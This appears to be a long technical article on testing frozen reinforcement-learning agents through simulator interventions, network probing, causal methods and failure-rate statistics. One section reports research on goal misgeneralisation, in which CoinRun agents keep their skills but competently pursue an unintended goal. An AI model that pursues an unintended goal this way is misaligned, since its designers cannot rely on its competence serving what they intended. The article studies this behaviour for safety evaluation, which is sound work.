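If the score falls after an experimenter changes a cue, the agent's performance depends on that cue in the situations tested. The drop alone doesn't show that the cue is a shortcut. Hiding the ball in Pong would hurt any good player's score, but the ball is not a shortcut. A shortcut matters in practice only if its connection with success can break where the agent will be used. In ordinary Pong the opponent always follows the ball, so an agent that follows the opponent does no worse for it.

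An agent that performs worse after a cue is changed may not rely on that cue. The altered image may be so unlike anything from training that the network responds badly to the image as a whole. An agent that has never seen Pong with only one paddle might fail for that reason, even if it normally tracks the ball. Similarly, a displayed score in Amidar that jumps about or starts at 3,000 may disrupt a network that doesn't use the score.

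An intervention can also change several relevant things at once, which Atrey and colleagues call a *fat-hand* intervention. Moving a player to a new square, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy. Freezing the opponent in Pong changes the cue, but also where the opponent stands when it next has to reach the ball, which may make points easier or harder to win.

A score that stays the same when a cue is removed is also ambiguous, because the agent may normally use that cue but switch to another when it is missing. Suppose a Pong agent uses the opponent's height when it can see the opponent and the ball's height when it cannot. Hiding the opponent would then have no effect on the score, even though the agent relies on the opponent's height in every ordinary game.

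An experimenter can separate these possibilities by changing the suspected cue alone, then the cue that usually goes with it, then both, and finally something irrelevant that takes up as much of the image. The invented figures below show the percentage of balls that five Pong agents would return. Each agent returns 95% normally and 20% when it has no cue it can use.

| What the experimenter hides | Uses only the opponent | Uses only the ball | Can use either | Needs both | Fails on any strange image |
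|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent | 20 | 95 | 95 | 20 | 20 |
| The ball | 95 | 20 | 95 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| An irrelevant patch of equal size | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 20 |

Every agent has a different column, but no single row distinguishes all of them. A tester who only hid the opponent would group together three agents with quite different habits. Only the irrelevant patch separates the agent that needs both cues from the one that fails on any strange image.

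The effect of one cue can therefore depend on whether the other is present. Let Y₁₁ be the average score when both are visible, Y₀₁ the score with the opponent hidden, Y₁₀ the score with the ball hidden and Y₀₀ the score with both hidden. The opponent's effect is

Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ when the ball is visible, and Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ when it is hidden.

For the agent that can use either cue, the first difference is 95 − 95 = 0 and the second is 95 − 20 = 75. Only the second difference shows that the agent can use the opponent as a cue.

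Two patches of the same size may not be equally unfamiliar to a network, so it is better to test several irrelevant changes than one. In Breakout, turning all the bricks red left PPO's score intact, although the bricks cover far more of the screen than the paddle and ball. It also helps to build the test from familiar parts. In the T-maze, the agent had seen both floors and both reward positions during training, and only their combination was new, so the test departed less from training than hiding the paddle does.

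An agent's behaviour can be stronger evidence of the cues it uses than its score. An experimenter could save a game of Pong as the ball approaches, move the opponent's paddle up by ten pixels in one branch and down by ten in another, and compare the agent's next moves. If the agent's paddle shifts in the same direction as the opponent's in both branches, the agent is using the opponent's height. If the strange image were merely disrupting the network, there would be no reason for its errors to follow the opponent's paddle. The corridor agent provided the same kind of evidence when it walked to the wrong end after a push.

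Behaviour can also reveal a difference when the score does not change. In another DeepMind task, the agent needs a key to reach a reward if a door is closed, but can walk through if it is open. One agent fetched the key only when the door was closed, while another, trained only with closed doors, fetched it every time. Both reached the reward in either case, so their success rates could not show that only the first agent took account of the door.

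### Lost skill or a different goal?

An agent that gets no reward in a changed environment may have lost the ability to do anything useful there, or it may be competently doing something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second case *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent keeps its skills but pursues an unintended goal.

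The main example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin on the way. When it missed the coin, it scored zero, the same as if it had failed at the first obstacle.

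Langosco and colleagues therefore counted failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralisation, in which it missed the coin but reached the end. They also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. The trained agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, even when it had trained only with coins at the end, so it was not completely indifferent to the coin. This baseline is needed because skill alone can raise the number of coins an agent collects. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a trained agent may do slightly better because it has learned to avoid monsters and lava.

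Sometimes the problem barely affects the return. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were worthless. If the agent still opens every chest, its total reward is unchanged and only the delay shows that something is wrong.

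The training may also leave the goal undetermined. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This shows that it relied more on colour than on shape. Its choice was a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training had distinguished the two.

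To define goal misgeneralisation without relying on a viewer's impression, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what happened in a run:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first sum covers explanations in which the behaviour is the pursuit of some reward function R. The second covers those in which it is the output of a *device*, a policy d that does not optimise anything. The η terms are the prior plausibility of each reward function or device. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the test is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

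The definition makes the idea precise, but the result depends on η. Almost any behaviour is ideal for some reward function, including one that rewards exactly that behaviour, so the comparison is informative only if η gives such contrived functions little weight. Langosco and colleagues calculated the sums for a small gridworld. For the larger games, they proposed a likely goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted it. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" both fitted, and they needed further experiments to favour "move right".

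An agent that scores poorly in hidden-opponent Pong may be trying to return the ball but using the opponent's paddle as a poor sign of where the ball will be, or it may have learned to line up its own paddle with the opponent's. Both explanations predict the same moves whenever the opponent is visible and poor play when it is hidden, so the low score doesn't show whether the agent has the wrong goal. The two-maze agent's habit of following the floor could likewise come from a poor cue or a wrong goal.

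The distinction between skill and goal matters most when someone tries to repair the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and rating them. Better predictions would reduce failures of skill, but they could make matters worse if the ratings favour the wrong outcome, because the agent would reach that outcome more reliably. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that became better at jumping would run past the coin more often.

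Varying the coin's position during training can separate the coin from the end of the level. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins elsewhere. These results support the diagnosis, since the agents could evidently learn to go for the coin once reaching the end of the level no longer always earned the same reward.

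### Changing the network instead of the room

The tests so far change what the agent encounters and record what it does. An experimenter with access to the network can also change the network's internal values while the agent observes an ordinary scene. In the four equations that describe an agent and its environment, such an edit can alter the agent's memory, m, without changing the world or the observation.

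Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to find out whether an agent plans ahead. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting the results of its moves. It still behaves as if it plans, and it performs better when it has extra time to compute. Rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour, so the researchers looked inside the network.

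They first searched for information about future moves. The network's memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the numbers g for one square and gives each possible answer k a score

l_k = w_k · g,

where w_k is a list of 32 weights. One probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square later in the episode, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. The network had therefore worked out something about its future moves that a simple classifier could not read from the puzzle itself.

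When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues intervened inside the network by editing the representations of the plan. They report that this could steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen. The puzzle on the board stayed the same, so the change in behaviour must have come from the edit.

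The same method could help explain why the Pong agent fails when the opponent is hidden. Its network might not represent the ball's position, or it might represent the position but not use it to control the paddle. A probe for the ball's height would help distinguish these cases. If the probe succeeds, the experimenter could edit the network's representation of that height and see whether the paddle moves.

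Edits to a network need the same controls as edits to an image. A large edit can push the network's numbers outside their usual range and make the agent behave oddly, whatever concept the edit was meant to change. Adding a random pattern of the same size shows how much disruption to expect from size alone. An edit aimed at one concept may also alter others that share the same numbers. If an edit has no effect, that does not prove that the agent ignores the information. Bush and colleagues found the same concepts in all three layers of their network, so the agent may still be able to use one copy after another is changed.

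## How does this kind of test differ from causal machine learning?

*Causal machine learning* is a group of methods that learn causal structure or causal effects from data, or use them to train a model. Fujimoto and colleagues use counterfactual analysis only to evaluate performance, and they state that they propose no causal machine learning method and no model that learns causal representations. The two kinds of work may be confused because interventions and counterfactuals are basic tools of both.

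### What a tester does not have to learn

Methods that use causal ideas differ in what the researcher already knows, what they estimate, what data they use, and whether they change the agent. In a simulator test, the experimenter starts with a trained agent and a program that runs its environment. They set the cause themselves and estimate its effect on the agent's score from runs made for that purpose, without training the agent further.

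The experimenter does not have to learn any causal structure, because the simulator's code already works as a structural causal model. People can run that code without reading it, as they do with commercial Atari games. Suppose moving a reward sends an agent past a pit, and the agent sometimes falls in. The total effect, measured against the control run, includes those falls even if the experimenter has never noticed the pit.

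The drawback is that each result applies only to the change that produced it. An accurate causal model could also predict the effects of changes nobody has made, which is one reason researchers try to learn such models.

### Finding out what causes what

*Causal discovery* infers from data which variables affect which. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, the DeepMind paper with the pick-up room, gives a small example. A blue and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One agent, the leader, chooses its steps at random, and the other copies it except for occasional random steps. The analyst wants to know which agent leads.

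Watching them cannot settle this. With B and R for the two agents' steps, any table of joint frequencies fits both explanations:

P(B, R) = P(B) P(R | B) = P(R) P(B | R).

The probability that blue leads therefore stays at 0.5 however long the analyst watches. Pushing the red agent to the left breaks the tie. If blue leads, it still goes left half the time, but if red leads, blue will usually follow. Suppose an imitator matches its leader in 90% of steps. By Bayes' rule, the probability that blue leads is then

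- 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 if blue also goes left
- 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 if blue goes right.

DeepMind's estimates were 0.361 and 0.823. One push is weak evidence, but if blue followed in nine out of ten pushes, the probability that blue leads would fall to about 2.5%.

In this example, the analyst intervened to find the direction of an arrow in a causal diagram. In the pick-up room, that direction was already known because the simulator places the reward before the agent moves. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025), agents build a *world model*, a model of how their environment works. Observation alone can leave several causal diagrams that fit equally well, so the agents intervene to narrow them down.

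Discovery of this kind needs a list of variables, which a camera image does not supply. *Causal representation learning* tries to find suitable variables, or at least features that stay relevant when the rest of the scene changes. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, trained simulated robot arms from images while the simulator changed the colours of the table and background. Their method also trains the network to place two images close together if the underlying states i and j are equivalent for the task. The distance between two such states is

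d(i, j) = max over actions a of [(1 − c) |R(i, a) − R(j, a)| + c W(P(i, a), P(j, a))],

where R is the immediate reward, P the distribution of next states, W a measure of the distance between two distributions, and c a weight between 0 and 1. Two images that differ only in the colour of the table have a distance of zero, so the network learns to ignore the colour.

A tester could repaint the same table to see whether a finished agent's score falls. Mozifian and colleagues use the repainting to train the agent, so they count an intervention as valid only if it helps the agent generalise. A tester has no such restriction and may change the friction or hide the target. The amount of intervention needed also differs. Mozifian and colleagues can guarantee that the causes of the reward are identifiable if training includes an intervention on every state variable and the reward depends linearly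 on those variables, with Gaussian noise. A tester who wants to measure the effect of one change on a frozen agent needs to make only that change.

### Causal knowledge in training

*Causal reinforcement learning* uses causal methods to train or evaluate agents. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, divides the field into causal representation learning, counterfactual policy learning, learning from confounded records, transfer to new settings, and explanation. Its central distinction is again between observing an action, P(s′, r | s, a), and intervening to set it, P(s′, r | s, do(a)), where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward.

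The two can differ in medical records, for example. Doctors may give aggressive treatment to patients who seem severely ill in ways the record doesn't show. These patients do worse on average, so an algorithm that learns from the records may estimate that a helpful treatment is harmful. If the records include severity, the algorithm can correct for it with an adjustment formula like the one for the grass-and-sand maze.

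A frozen agent in an ordinary simulator chooses its actions from its observations, its memory and its own random draws. If the simulator draws fresh noise for each step, no hidden factor affects both the action and what follows from a given state, so an outcome has the same probability whether the agent chose the action or the tester set it. Much of causal reinforcement learning deals with such hidden factors, which are absent from these tests.

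*CausalWorld* (2020) combines the two approaches in a benchmark where a simulated three-fingered robot moves blocks into a goal shape. Its interventions can be used for training or testing. The standard evaluation has 12 protocols of 200 episodes each. One changes nothing, another changes only the mass of the blocks, and the last changes every available variable. The score is the share of the goal's volume that the blocks fill.

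*Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* uses this benchmark to train and test agents with CausalCF, a method that alternates between two phases.

1. A network watches the robot and blocks for 30 steps. It then receives a changed starting situation and predicts what will happen, and the simulator supplies the correct answer. In learning to predict, the network forms an internal list of numbers, which the researchers call its causal representation.
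2. The researchers attach these numbers to everything the agent observes and train it to move the blocks, with a new goal in each episode.

In training, an agent that practised with changing goals but had no causal representation scored about 0.8 after seven million steps, while CausalCF scored above 0.9 in the same environment. CausalCF did at least as well as the other agents in 10 of the 12 tests.

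This is some evidence that the method helps, but it does not show that the causal content of the numbers was responsible. The count of ten includes ties. The prediction network also learned from the actions of an already trained agent supplied with the benchmark, while the agent without the representation did not have that help. A comparison with an agent given a meaningless list of numbers of the same length would be informative. The researchers also transferred the representation from a pushing task to a picking task, where the new agent matched or beat one without it in eight of the 12 tests. They take this as confirmation that the representation captures causal mechanisms, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from eight results that include ties.

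The 12 protocols are simulator tests of finished agents. Causal methods produced some of those agents, but the tests would work the same way on agents from ordinary training.

The causal knowledge used in training can be as small as one yes-or-no label. In *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021) disturbed an agent's observations with noise, black-outs, frozen frames and adversarial attacks. During training, the agent's network received a label stating whether the current observation was disturbed. It learned to predict this label and to switch between two sub-networks accordingly. The network did not receive the label in the tests, and Yang and colleagues report that the agent still did better than the standard algorithm under all four kinds of disturbance. Fujimoto and colleagues also attacked images, but they only measured the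 effect on agents that other people had trained.

### When only records are left

Researchers who want to know whether a patient who died would have lived under a trained agent's treatment policy cannot rerun the case. They have only the record of what the doctors did. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) adapts Buesing and colleagues' procedure to this situation. The method infers the noise from the record, then replays the case with the agent's treatments.

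The difficulty is that records do not show how the noise determines the outcome. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under the recorded treatment and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under the other. Suppose the recorded outcome was number 2.

One way to generate such outcomes is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one per outcome, and draw a random number U. If the intervals lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 means that U fell between 0.25 and 0.50, a range that belongs to outcome 3 under the other treatment. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, that range belongs to outcome 4 under the other treatment. The two orders couple the noise differently but give exactly the same probabilities for each treatment, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

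Oberst and Sontag rule out the first answer because it seems unreasonable. The other treatment makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so it should not turn a 2 into a 3. They require *counterfactual stability*, which means that outcome i can change to outcome j only if the new treatment raises the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. One mechanism with this property is the Gumbel-max model, in which

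outcome = the j with the largest value of log p_j + g_j.

Here p_j is the probability of outcome j, and each g_j is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution. The counterfactual keeps the g values and changes only the probabilities.

| How the noise determines the outcome | What the other treatment would have produced |
|---|---|
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Outcome 3 |
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Outcome 4 |
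| Gumbel-max model | Outcome 2 with probability 0.77, outcome 4 with probability 0.23 |

Counterfactual stability is plausible, but nobody can test it with data. It affects the answers for individual patients but not the average over all patients, which depends only on the probabilities.

The average can also be wrong for other reasons, as Oberst and Sontag show with a simulation of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They generated records of 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy, then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. They used the remaining data to learn a model of the illness and trained a new policy on that model. Two standard methods of evaluating a policy from records gave the new policy a higher estimate than the old one, and the counterfactual method's estimate was just as optimistic. When Oberst and Sontag ran the new policy in the simulator,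 it did worse than the old one.

The counterfactual method was still useful for finding the fault. It identified the 10% of patients who had died but who the model predicted would survive under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor could see this in the chart, but the model did not have that information. Running the policy directly in the simulator was enough to show that it was worse, without the learned model or an assumption about noise.

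### Models of the agent itself

The unknown system can also be the agent. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) describes an algorithm that learns when an agent can perform each action and what the action changes. The algorithm uses two kinds of intervention. To find an action's preconditions, it searches for starting states in which the agent can carry out the action. To find its effects, it has the agent follow a chosen plan and observes the result.

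Suppose a robot can open a door only while holding a key. The algorithm would place it in states with and without the key, and learn that holding the key is a precondition and the door being open is an effect. The paper argues that the resulting model is sound and complete, meaning that it contains all of the agent's true preconditions and effects and no others. The model describes what the robot can do, but not how often it chooses to open the door or how much reward it loses when somebody moves the key, which a performance test would measure.

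The DeepMind work falls between performance tests and learned causal models. It keeps the agents frozen and intervenes in the simulator, but then uses the results to fit a causal model. In most of the experiments, the analyst sets the model's structure by choosing a few variables and drawing the arrows between them, and uses the runs only to estimate the probabilities.

In DeepMind's experiment with the two gated rooms, the researchers used such a model to infer an unknown agent's choice in the other room. They treated the episode as one they could not rerun, as might happen with an agent in the real world or with proprietary software. The inference assumed that the agent was either a red-lover or a green-lover, and that the two types were equally likely.

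After one red pick-up, the model gave a probability of 0.996 that the agent was a red-lover. If each type also takes its favourite colour with a probability of 0.996, the probability of red in the other room is

0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992,

which is the published answer. The remaining doubt may come mainly from the flat prior and the limited number of reference runs.

The assumption about the population matters far more. A third type of agent might pick red in the observed room and green in the other. If all three types are equally common and make no mistakes, seeing the agent pick red rules out the green-lover but leaves the other two types equally likely. The probability that it would pick red in the other room then falls from 0.992 to 0.5. The DeepMind researchers warn that such counterfactuals are meaningless without a suitable reference population.

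### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

An experimenter does not need to learn a causal model to run a simulator test, but a sufficiently robust agent may have to learn one. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem to this effect in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their theorem uses *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best expected score attainable under the same conditions.

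The theorem considers *local interventions*, which set a variable to a fixed value or change it by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as moving an object two squares to the left. It also includes random mixtures of these. Let π_σ be the agent's policy under a shift σ and π*_σ the best policy. If

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ for every such mixture σ,

where U is the score and δ the permitted regret, then an analyst who knows how U is calculated can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policies alone. The model covers every variable that influences the score, including those the agent cannot see. Its errors shrink to zero as δ does, and for small δ they grow in proportion to it.

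An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. For example, an agent might earn one point for correctly predicting whether a lamp is on, without seeing it. Somebody turns the switch on with probability q and otherwise removes the bulb. The agent knows q. If the switch works 80% of the time, the lamp is on with probability 0.8q, so the best prediction changes from "off" to "on" at q = 0.625. An analyst who sees the agent change its prediction there can calculate the switch's reliability as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

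If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it could change its prediction anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, so the analyst's estimate would lie between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt's proof similarly works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

The theorem holds for almost all tasks in which the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities and the agent's decision does not affect the score by changing the environment. Predicting the lamp is a task of this kind.

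Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies under such shifts. They conclude that learning a causal model is necessary for robust adaptation, however the agent was trained. This claim is about the information in the agent's policies, and it does not imply that researchers could find a causal diagram inside the network.

An agent that passes a finite set of simulator tests does not meet the theorem's conditions, for several reasons.

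- **Coverage.** The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on all the environment's variables. If an analyst tests the lamp agent only at q = 0.5 and q = 0.7, and it predicts correctly both times, the switch's reliability could be anywhere from 0.71 to 1. An agent could also memorise a good response to each tested change and have none for the rest.
- **Loss is not regret.** A simulator test usually compares the agent's score with its own control run. An agent that scores 50 in both runs has lost nothing, but its regret is 50 if the best agent could score 100.
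- **Actions have consequences.** In Atari games and robot tasks, the agent's moves change the environment and so affect its score. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such tasks, but the 2024 proof does not cover them.
- **One rule may be enough.** In the pick-up room, an agent that sees the reward can always walk towards it. This is the best policy wherever the reward lies, so success in all four directions does not require knowledge of how the simulator chooses the position.

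Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would reveal part of the causal model, as the two lamp tests did. Failing a test doesn't prove that an agent has no causal model, because the agent may have one and use it badly.

### The approaches side by side

| Approach | What the researcher knows beforehand | What they estimate | From what data | Do they alter the agent? |
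|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator test of a frozen agent | How to run the environment and set the cause | The effect of a chosen change on the score | Control and treated runs | No |
| Causal discovery | The list of variables | Which variables affect which | Observations, often with interventions | It needs no trained agent |
| Causal representation learning | What to vary in training | Features that stay relevant under variation | Observations from varied environments | Yes, if the agent trains on the features |
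| Causal reinforcement learning | Anything from nothing to a full causal diagram | Causal effects or features, and a policy | Training runs or records | Yes |
| Counterfactual evaluation from records | An assumption about the noise | What another policy would have done in recorded cases | Past cases | No |
| Learned causal model of an agent | The terms that describe states and actions | When the agent can act, and with what effects | Its responses to chosen states and plans | No |
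| DeepMind's causal analysis | Usually a causal diagram drawn by the analyst | The probabilities in the diagram | Simulator runs with and without interventions | No |
| Richens and Everitt's reconstruction | How the score is calculated | A causal model of the environment | The agent's policy under every shift | No |

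## How far does a result reach beyond the runs, changes and agent tested?

An agent that passes 30 test runs may still fail the next one, or fail under a change nobody tried. Another agent from the same training procedure may fail where this one succeeded. An experimenter can reduce uncertainty about further runs under the same conditions by adding runs, but reducing uncertainty about other changes or other agents requires testing with other changes and other agents.

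### From clean runs to a failure rate

Suppose an agent fails in k of N independent runs under one fixed condition. Its true failure rate p is the share of runs it would fail if the test went on forever. The *Clopper–Pearson upper bound* is the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at a chosen level of confidence. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with a probability of only δ:

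Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N−j) = δ.

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to pick j runs out of N, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. If the agent never failed, only the term (1 − p)^N remains on the left, and the bound becomes

p_max = 1 − δ^(1/N).

If an agent completes 30 runs without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5%. An agent that failed 9.5% of the time would still complete about one in 20 sets of 30 runs without failing.

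| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an agent never fails, the number of runs needed to show that its failure rate is below a given limit is roughly three divided by that limit. The number rises quickly once the agent fails at all. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. In the last case the agent failed in 4.4% of its runs, and it takes many runs to distinguish 4.4% from 5%.

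A single failure refutes the claim that an agent never fails, but not the claim that it fails at most 5% of the time. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 5% has a nearly 80% chance of failing at least once in 30 runs. Rejecting the 5% claim at the 95% confidence level would take at least five failures in 30 runs.

### Which runs count as independent?

The bound treats the N runs as separate draws from the same distribution. In a deterministic simulator, running ten seeds three times each produces 30 runs but only ten different results. If all of them are clean, the bound is 25.9%, not the 9.5% that 30 separate draws would give.

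Control and treated runs can share seeds without invalidating either group's bound, because each run within a group still has its own seed. Sharing seeds also makes the estimated difference between the groups more precise. An experimenter can therefore draw 59 seeds independently and use each one once in both conditions, but it would be a mistake to pool the two groups and count 118 independent runs.

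Seeds can also stop being a fair test of an agent if the developer used them to choose it. Suppose a developer tests five agents, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and keeps any that complete 59 runs without a failure. Each agent has a 4.8% chance of passing. If the agents' failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The developer should test the chosen agent again on new seeds.

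A similar problem arises when the experimenter decides during the test whether to continue. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. Stopping early because an agent is clearly failing is harmless, but each extra chance to pass makes it more likely that an agent that should fail will pass. Suppose the experimenter checks the results after 45, 77 and 105 runs, and passes the agent if it has had no failures, at most one, or at most two, respectively. Each limit gives 90% confidence on its own, but an agent with a failure rate of exactly 5% would pass at one of the three checks about 17.6% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. The experimenter can avoid this by setting the number of runs beforehand or by using stricter limits designed for repeated checks.

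### Certifying an agent over a grid of noise

CORE-RL tests agents that a buyer receives as a sealed program or an online service, where the buyer can send observations and receive actions but cannot inspect the network. GS and colleagues tried it on three simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark: a four-legged walker (Ant), a car, and a simple robot called Point. They trained agents with PPO and TRPO, another common algorithm, and with a "Lagrangian" version of each that penalises unsafe behaviour during training.

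An episode counts as a failure if the robot does not complete its task or if its safety cost exceeds 100. Both criteria matter because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. The TRPO walker failed at its task in 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%.

GS and colleagues then added noise to the sensor readings and the motor commands at three levels each, giving nine conditions. They ran every agent for 10,000 episodes per condition. An agent passed a condition if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. To have 90% confidence in all nine bounds at once, they used the *Bonferroni correction*, which allows each bound an error probability of 0.1/9, or about 1.1%. The correction would raise the number of clean runs needed from 45 to 88 per condition, but with 10,000 runs it raises the bounds only slightly.

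Only two of the 12 agents passed without noise, and both were trained with the Lagrangian version of TRPO. The table shows how often these two agents and the car trained the same way failed under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

| Noise | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% (pass) | 4.6% (fail) | 2.9% (pass) |
| Motors, level 0.10 | 36.0% (fail) | 4.4% (pass) | 3.0% (pass) |
| Sensors, level 0.05 | 92.0% (fail) | 74.1% (fail) | 38.9% (fail) |
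| Both, level 0.10 | 92.5% (fail) | 84.2% (fail) | 68.2% (fail) |

The car's failure rate was only a quarter of a percentage point lower with motor noise than without it. That is less than the standard error of the difference, so it is not good evidence that noise helps. The car still went from fail to pass, because the upper bound on its failure rate moved from 5.10% to 4.84%, across the 5% line. Pass and fail labels exaggerate small differences near the line, so a map of them should also show the failure rates.

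In GS and colleagues' results table, the Lagrangian TRPO car passes every condition in which its commands are delayed by two or five steps, although they write that it is unreliable under delay. The five-step delay lowered its average return from 23.4 to 18.6 without making it fail more often, so a buyer who cared about return would judge the agent differently from one who cared about failures.

The verdict also depends on the safety limit. With small bounded disturbances to the car, the average upper bound was 5.2% at a limit of 100, 22.0% at 50 and 46.4% at 25. Training also used a limit of 25, but applied it to the average cost, whereas the test applies its limit to every episode.

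For average return, GS and colleagues use *Hoeffding's inequality*. If every episode's return lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ the true average μ satisfies

μ ≥ m − (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

where m is the average in the test. The Lagrangian TRPO agent for Point averaged 21.7 without noise, and its lower bound was −278. This is correct but almost useless. The gap of 300 points implies an assumed range of 20,000 points for the return of a single episode, about a thousand times the average. GS and colleagues also describe the bound as the minimum reward an agent would receive, but it limits only the average, and single episodes can fall below it.

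### Reaching other mixtures of conditions

A bound on the failure rate applies to the distribution of situations that the experimenter sampled. If a share q_i of test runs contains situation i, and the agent fails there with probability p_i, its overall failure rate is

p = Σ_i q_i p_i.

Imagine an agent that fails whenever the reward is in the north and never otherwise. If the reward is in the north in 1% of test runs, the agent's failure rate is 1%, and it has a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without failing. The experimenter would then conclude that it fails at most 5% of the time, which is true under the test conditions. But the agent would fail half the time in a room where half the rewards are in the north.

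The result extends to some other mixtures of situations. If no situation is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the failure rate in the test. If c is 3, a bound of 5% becomes 15%. In the room with northern rewards, c is 50, so the same bound becomes 250% and rules nothing out. No value of c covers a situation that arises in use but never occurred in the test.

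An agent can also withstand one kind of noise but fail often under another with a similar nominal level. Uniform random noise on the car's sensors at level 0.05 raised the Lagrangian TRPO agent's failure rate from 4.6% to 56.2%, but the rate was only 4.7% under what GS and colleagues call adversarial disturbances at level 0.06. A disturbance chosen to do harm should do at least as much damage as random noise within the same limits, so either the two scales differ or the attack was weak.

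### Combinations of changes

Experimenters often change one thing at a time because this makes it easy to see what caused the result. If a simulator has ten adjustable properties with three levels each, this takes 21 conditions (the ordinary one plus two for each property), but there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible combinations. To show with 95% confidence overall that the failure rate is at most 5% in every combination, the agent would need 273 runs without a failure in each, or about 16 million runs in total.

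Testing the properties separately can be badly misleading when their effects don't simply add up, as with the PPO car agent. GS and colleagues tested this agent with the car's surroundings arranged as usual and in a way they call mildly changed, each with and without uniform sensor noise at level 0.05.

| Layout | Failure rate without noise | Failure rate with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 64.8% |
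| Mildly changed | 90.9% | 69.9% |

Noise raises the failure rate by 45 points in the ordinary layout and lowers it by 21 in the changed one. Adding the separate effects of noise and the layout change to the ordinary failure rate would predict an impossible 136% failure rate when both apply. In the changed layout without noise, the agent always completed its task but exceeded the safety limit in 90.9% of episodes. With noise, it failed at the task in 62.2% of episodes and exceeded the limit in only 14.1%, perhaps because an agent that can't find its goal also runs into fewer hazards.

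The same experiment had a third layout, labelled hard. Without noise, all four car agents failed less often in it than in the mild layout, so passing a severe version of a change does not guarantee passing a milder one.

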